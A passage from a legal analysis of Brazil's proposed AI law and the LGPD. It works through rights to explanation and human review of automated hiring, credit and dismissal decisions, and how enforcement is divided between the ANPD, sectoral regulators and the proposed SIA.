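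The bill would require more, because Article 14 III lists recruitment as high-risk. The chain would have to explain this particular rejection, and the applicant could contest it and have a person review it. The chain might not know how the tool arrived at 41 points, so Article 18 would require the software firm to supply information that makes the results interpretable, although the firm could protect its trade secrets. The chain should set a deadline for the firm's response in their contract.

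If a recruiter sees the 41 points, reads the CV and rejects the applicant, Article 20 of the LGPD no longer applies, because the decision is not solely automated. The applicant can still request access to their personal data under Article 18, possibly including the score. Under the bill, the tool remains high-risk as long as the score influences the recruiter, and the applicant can ask for an explanation of the score and contest it. It is less clear whether the chain must have a second person review the rejection, because Article 6 III covers decisions and the recruiter, not the tool, made this one.

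The hardest case is one where a recruiter approves 400 rejections in ten minutes without opening a CV. The applicant could argue that the decision was still solely automated in substance. That is the better reading of Article 20 of the LGPD, since otherwise any company could avoid it by having someone click to approve each decision. But the ANPD has not yet settled the question. Article 18 of the bill would at least make the facts easier to establish, by requiring deployers to document how much human supervision contributed to a system's results.

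### A refused borrower

If a bank's app automatically refuses a customer a personal loan, Article 20 of the LGPD clearly covers the decision, because the article mentions credit profiles. Brazil's credit reporting law, Law 12.414/2011, also lets people on its register ask for a review of solely automated decisions and for the main criteria behind their risk analysis. Neither law requires a human to carry out the review.

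If a credit analyst signs off on the refusal, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated, but that argument would be weaker if the analyst almost always followed a score. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling does not bind Brazilian courts, but its reasoning would fit Article 20, which covers decisions that define a credit profile. Even if the borrower loses this argument, the case law of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) gives consumers a right to know which personal information went into a credit score and where that information came from.

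The borrower's rights under the AI bill depend on whether the loan is an "essential" service under Article 14 IV. If it is, the borrower can demand an explanation and contest the score, whether or not an analyst signed off. If the app made the decision alone, the borrower can also get a human review. If the loan is not essential, the bill's specific rights to explanation and review do not apply, and the borrower must rely mainly on existing law.

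The Central Bank could settle this in its list of high-risk uses, for example by treating a mortgage as essential but not a loan for a new television. The European Union's AI Act avoids the problem by listing the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for fraud detection. The Chamber would help by doing the same.

The consumer bill that a Chamber committee approved in June 2026 could give the borrower a human reviewer without any debate about essential services. Deputy David Soares wrote the approved text, which combines three proposals. According to TeleSíntese, consumers could ask for the criteria behind automated decisions such as credit analysis, within the limits of trade secrecy, then appeal and request human review. A rejected job applicant would probably not benefit, because applying for a job does not make someone a consumer.

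### Dismissals by algorithm

In amendments 180 and 188, Senators Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho proposed that the AI bill's guidelines on protecting workers guarantee human review of automated decisions to discipline or dismiss them. Gomes rejected both amendments, arguing that the guidelines already contained minimum guarantees and that the executive branch was the right place to develop the debate.

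The rejection of the amendments probably matters less than it seems. Article 14 III covers decisions to end work contracts and the evaluation of workers' performance and behaviour, so a worker dismissed by an algorithm would still have a right to human review under Article 6, subject to that article's qualifiers. The amendments would have stated the guarantee more firmly, but they would have put it among guidelines for public policy, where a worker might have found it hard to enforce.

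Some workers can already use the LGPD to challenge an AI decision. In 2024 the STJ recognised that Article 20 can apply when a ride-hailing platform removes a driver. This helps people who work through apps, because they may have no manager to complain to.

### Is a human reviewer worth guaranteeing?

The best argument for a human reviewer is that a machine tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the CV-screening tool marks down an applicant for a two-year employment gap spent caring for a sick parent. Running the tool again would not help, but a recruiter could take the reason for the gap into account and, after seeing several similar cases, ask the software firm to change the tool.

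Cost is a reasonable concern for a small company that receives many complaints, though lighter rules like those Congress intended in 2019 could reduce it. A more serious objection is that human review may not work. Research on automation bias has found that people often accept a computer's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. A reviewer who has two minutes per case and sees the score first may just confirm it. Human reviewers also have their own biases, and two of them may treat the same applicant differently.

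The Brazilian debate has produced little evidence on these claims. Bolsonaro's veto message gave no figures on the cost of human review, and when Gomes rejected the amendments on dismissals, he cited no evidence on how often human review corrects errors. The ANPD could start by asking large employers and lenders how many decisions people contest and how many of those the reviewers change. If reviewers almost never change a decision, the ANPD should check whether they have the time, information and authority to do so.

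## Finding the responsible regulator: the ANPD and the proposed SIA

If the supermarket chain ignores a rejected applicant's request for a review, the applicant can complain to the ANPD, which enforces the LGPD in every sector. The AI bill would instead divide enforcement among a network of regulators called the National AI Regulation and Governance System (SIA), so the responsible authority would depend on the company's line of business.

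### The Senate's design

The ANPD would coordinate the SIA but would not rank above the other regulators. It would write the general rules, while sectoral authorities would write and enforce the rules for their own fields.

Article 46 lets the ANPD issue binding rules on the algorithmic impact assessment, the reporting of serious incidents, and the information that companies must publish about their AI systems. It can also issue "general rules" on AI, though the bill does not define that phrase. Under Articles 16 and 48, sectoral authorities receive the impact assessments, punish breaches, and decide which uses in their fields are high-risk. Their rules take precedence on technical questions.

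If an activity has no regulator, Article 47 gives the ANPD full powers to make rules, inspect and punish. Retail has no federal regulator, so the supermarket chain would probably answer to the ANPD for its CV-screening tool. Article 45 lets the executive choose the SIA's members, so this could change if it added the labour ministry.

The water utility is a harder case because state and municipal agencies regulate water supply in Brazil, but the bill defines sectoral authorities as federal bodies. The federal water agency, ANA, only issues reference standards for the local agencies. Article 47 does not clearly apply either, because the utility has a regulator. The government could solve this by putting ANA on the list.

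Anyone who cannot tell which authority is responsible could start with the ANPD, because Article 46 gives it the task of handling anonymous complaints.

The SIA would also include two new bodies. The Permanent Council for AI Regulatory Cooperation (CRIA) would bring the ANPD together with sectoral authorities and civil society to draft guidelines. The Committee of AI Experts and Scientists (CECIA) would give scientific advice. Senator Laércio Oliveira's amendment 150 would have added three representatives of business confederations to the SIA. Gomes rejected it because the SIA exists to coordinate public bodies, not to represent sectors of society.

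### Can Congress give the ANPD this job?

Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the president can introduce a bill that creates or abolishes bodies of the federal administration. In 2016 the Supreme Federal Court (STF) held that legislators may propose laws that cost the executive money, provided they do not deal with the structure or duties of its bodies. A senator introduced PL 2338/2023, and the Senate's text gives the ANPD many new duties.

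The original bill largely avoided this problem by letting the executive choose the authority. If the Senate's version became law, the STF could strike down the chapter on the SIA and leave companies with duties that no regulator had clear power to enforce. The STF has held that the president's signature does not cure this kind of defect.

The LGPD faced the same objection. In August 2018 President Temer vetoed the articles that created the ANPD because Congress had no right to propose them. He then created it himself through Provisional Measure 869. The AI bill is somewhat less exposed to the objection, since the ANPD now exists and Congress would only be adding to its duties. But the STF's wording covers duties as well as structure, so the objection could still succeed.

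On 8 December 2025 the government sent Congress its own bill on the SIA, PL 6237/2025. According to the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br, 2026), the government wanted to complement the Senate's bill and avoid a defect of initiative, which occurs when a legislator introduces a bill that only the president may introduce.

PL 6237/2025 is still before the Chamber. In May 2026 Jornal Empresas & Negócios expected it to return to the agenda together with the main bill, but there is no sign of a vote since. Ribeiro was still the main bill's rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). In its *Nota pública sobre o atual debate em torno da regulação* (2026), CGI.br asked the Chamber to leave adequate time between the rapporteur's new text and the final vote. The request is reasonable because the new text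 may determine which of the two designs is kept.

The government's bill could not work on its own, because it gives regulators powers over impact assessments and "new" high-risk uses but contains no initial list of such uses and no penalties. It also refers to general-purpose models of "material relevance", whereas the Senate's text refers to systemic risk. The government may therefore expect the Chamber to rewrite the main bill.

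Passing PL 6237/2025 as a separate law would probably be the safest answer to the constitutional objection. If the Chamber merged it into PL 2338/2023, opponents could still argue that the resulting law began with a senator.

### A council of ministers above the ANPD

The biggest change in PL 6237/2025 is a new body at the top, the Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA). Its members would be the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD. The bill, whose text Marques Junior reproduced, lets the CBIA approve strategic guidelines for AI regulation that the ANPD and the sectoral authorities must implement.

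| | Senate's bill | PL 6237/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the SIA | ANPD as coordinator | CBIA |
| Binding general rules | ANPD | ANPD, within the CBIA's guidelines |
| Residual regulator | ANPD | ANPD |
| Audits of high-risk systems | ANPD, in any sector | Sectoral authorities, and the ANPD as residual regulator |
| Joint investigations | High-risk systems | Any AI model or application, if there is well-founded suspicion of a breach |
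| CRIA | Forum for regulators and civil society | Advisory committee of civil society and business |

The ANPD would keep most of its rule-making power but would no longer head the system or have a general power to audit. CGI.br welcomed the collaborative approach of both bills and asked for a seat on the CRIA, since it already carries out research, training and public debates on AI.

The CBIA could weaken the ANPD's independence. Law 13.848/2019 protects Brazil's regulatory agencies from hierarchical control and gives their directors fixed terms, whereas the president can dismiss a minister at any time. If a ministry used AI to detect welfare fraud, for example, its minister could sit on the CBIA, which sets strategy for the authority investigating the system.

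This arrangement has a precedent, however. The National Monetary Council, made up of two ministers and the head of the Central Bank, makes rules that the Central Bank carries out, even though the Central Bank has had formal autonomy since 2021. An elected government can legitimately set AI policy, and the CBIA would have to consult the other SIA members before approving guidelines.

PL 6237/2025 does not define how detailed a "strategic guideline" can be. A guideline to put children's safety first would leave the ANPD free to decide cases, but a guideline to treat a particular industry leniently might not. The Chamber could reduce this risk with a clause that keeps the CBIA out of individual investigations and penalties.

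### Is the ANPD the right choice?

In its comments to the Senate in May 2024, the ANPD argued that it should have the central role because AI regulation and data protection overlap so much. A separate AI authority would have to apply similar rights to many of the same systems and might reach different conclusions. The ANPD already has powers over automated decisions under Article 20 of the LGPD.

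In slides dated 16 September 2025, the day of a Chamber hearing on the bill, Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, objected that most uses of AI involve no personal data. She may well be right about AI in general, since many of its uses in factories, farms and power grids do not depend on data about people. But the bill's main duties apply to high-risk systems, many of which make decisions about students, workers or migrants. Her objection is stronger against the ANPD's residual role, in which the agency might have to judge the safety of industrial software without any relevant experience.

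The Senate's design answers part of this objection by leaving technical questions to sectoral authorities. Palma (2025) defended that choice in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, a legal opinion commissioned by Data Privacy Brasil. AI can monitor dams, analyse medical tests and manage motorway traffic, and Palma argued that no single "super agency" could have the knowledge or budget to regulate all of this. Such an agency would also be at considerable risk of capture by the companies it regulates. But someone still has to keep the rules consistent, so Palma wanted a generalist coordinator that would deal with specific questions only in exceptional cases.

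Palma was concerned, however, that because the bill does not define "general rules", the ANPD could interpret its power very broadly and regulate banks or hospitals in detail. Palma proposed limiting these rules to cases provided for by law, the exercise of rights, safeguards against systemic risks or emergencies, and the coordination of the SIA.

It is also unclear what happens when the ANPD must act "in collaboration" with sectoral authorities and one of them disagrees. Palma suggested defining collaboration as non-binding, since the system could hardly work if every member had a veto. PL 6237/2025 takes a similar approach. The ANPD must consult the other members and publish its analysis of their comments, but it does not have to follow them.

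Carlos Portinho's amendment 156 and Mecias de Jesus's amendment 160 would have deleted both Article 46 V and Article 47, which gave the ANPD its residual powers in almost identical words. The two senators saw overlap and an undue concentration of power in the ANPD. Gomes replied that the provisions filled a gap and did not overlap with other regulators' powers, and he accepted the amendments only in part.

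His text of 3 December still contained both provisions. The later version that Palma quoted has only Article 47, so the senators removed the repetition but kept the power. Keeping it seems right because, without a residual regulator, a company in an unregulated industry could use a high-risk system without any authority checking it. As Palma pointed out, an industry would also have an incentive to get its regulator abolished.

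### Does the ANPD have the capacity?

Article 47 potentially covers every economic activity without its own regulator, including activities that do not exist yet. Palma warned that the ANPD might lack the capacity to oversee these activities, which would leave them regulated only on paper. The AI bill would add to the existing work of established regulators, but Palma expected it to be disruptive for the ANPD.

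In September 2025, the government turned the ANPD from an "authority" into a regulatory agency through Provisional Measure 1.317, which also provided for 200 specialist posts in data protection regulation. Palma described the measure as preparing the ANPD to coordinate the SIA.

In the same month, however, Law 15.211/2025 created rules to protect children online, including duties on age checks and parental supervision, and the government put the ANPD in charge of enforcing them. The new specialists will therefore not work only on AI. The ANPD's slow progress on its regulatory agenda is another reason for doubt.

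A new authority would not solve this problem, because it would have to hire staff and write procedures from scratch. The ANPD is probably the best available choice, but Congress should give it a larger budget along with the new duties. The bill's transition period would leave some time for recruitment but less for the ANPD's supervisory tasks.

### A bank that misuses data and discriminates

Suppose a bank's credit model uses card payments at pharmacies to predict which customers are ill. It also rejects people from mostly Black neighbourhoods more often than other customers with the same income and repayment record.

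The ANPD can already investigate the bank's use of the pharmacy data. Article 55-J of the LGPD gives it the power to inspect and penalise, and it would examine whether the bank had a legal basis for inferring health information and whether customers knew. The same article requires the ANPD and sectoral regulators to coordinate. Under Article 55-K, only the ANPD can impose the LGPD's penalties, and on data protection its powers prevail over those of other public bodies.

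Under banking rules, the Central Bank can examine how the bank manages the risks of its credit model and how it treats its customers. If the AI bill became law, the Central Bank could also check whether the bank complies with it. If the credit model counts as high-risk under the bill, this would include checking the impact assessment, the measures against bias and the explanations given to rejected customers.

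Both authorities could investigate the discrimination. The LGPD prohibits processing data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes, but that wording is hard to apply if the bank did not intend to discriminate. The bill's duties on bias concern the system's results, so the Central Bank might have the easier case.

The two authorities could also give the bank conflicting orders. The ANPD might tell it to delete data about customers' neighbourhoods, while the Central Bank might tell it to keep the data to test for bias. Article 55-K of the LGPD favours the ANPD, but Article 16 of the bill gives precedence to the Central Bank on technical questions. The ANPD should probably prevail on whether the bank may keep the data, since Article 46 of the bill leaves its LGPD powers intact.

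It would be better to settle such questions in advance. Article 46 IV lets the ANPD sign agreements with other regulators on how to coordinate their powers, and an agreement with the Central Bank could cover evidence, deadlines and who takes the lead. The two could also investigate together, but Article 49 §2 of the Senate's text provides for this only for high-risk systems. PL 6237/2025 has no such limit, which is an improvement because it is unclear whether a system used for ordinary consumer loans is high-risk.

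If the system also leaked customers' data, the bank might have to report the incident both to the ANPD under Article 48 of the LGPD and to the Central Bank under Article 42 of the bill.

### Could the bank pay twice?

The penalties in the LGPD and the bill are similar, but the bill's penalties can stop the AI system itself.

| | LGPD, Article 52 | AI bill, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the penalty on the bank | ANPD | Central Bank |
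| Maximum fine | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infringement | The same figures, but it is unclear whether R$50 million caps the 2% |
| Measures against data | Blocking or deletion | Ban on processing particular databases |
| Measures against activities | Suspension of a database or of processing, or a ban on processing activities | Temporary or permanent suspension of the system's development, supply or operation |
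| Other penalties | Warning, daily fine, publication of the infringement | Warning, publication, exclusion from regulatory test environments for up to five years |

If the bank's annual revenue in Brazil is R$20 billion, 2% of that is R$400 million. The ANPD could fine the bank at most R$50 million for one infringement of the LGPD. The Central Bank's maximum fine under the bill would be either R$50 million or R$400 million, depending on how courts read Article 50.

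Two fines would be fair if they punished different acts, such as using the pharmacy data unlawfully and failing to test the model for bias. But the bill also protects data subjects' rights under the LGPD, so both authorities could fine the bank for its use of the pharmacy data alone. Article 50 §3 also allows penalties under the Consumer Protection Code.

Mecias de Jesus's amendment 173 would have prevented authorities from adding up penalties for the same conduct. Gomes rejected it because the Senate's committee had already considered similar amendments. The bill requires authorities to consider earlier penalties only if they are final, so simultaneous investigations by the ANPD and the Central Bank could end in two full fines.

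Brazil's law on administrative procedure allows several public bodies to take a "coordinated decision", but Palma noted that the law excludes cases involving penalties. The Chamber could remove that exclusion for AI cases or, when two authorities punish the same act, require the second to deduct the first fine from its own.

Coordination is also uneven for the toughest measures. Before the ANPD suspends or bans a bank's data processing, Article 52 §6 of the LGPD requires it to consult the Central Bank. Article 50 of the bill does not require the Central Bank to consult the ANPD before banning the use of a database, even though such a ban is largely a data protection question. The Chamber should add this requirement to the bill.

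Article 50 §6 would also have the ANPD write the procedure and criteria for the bill's penalties, apparently for all regulators. Palma objected that this would interfere with the independence of agencies that already have their own rules, and proposed either limiting the ANPD's rules to the cases it handles itself or letting each authority write its own rules. A common method for calculating fines would still be useful, because without one a bank could be fined far more than a supermarket chain of the same size for the same breach.
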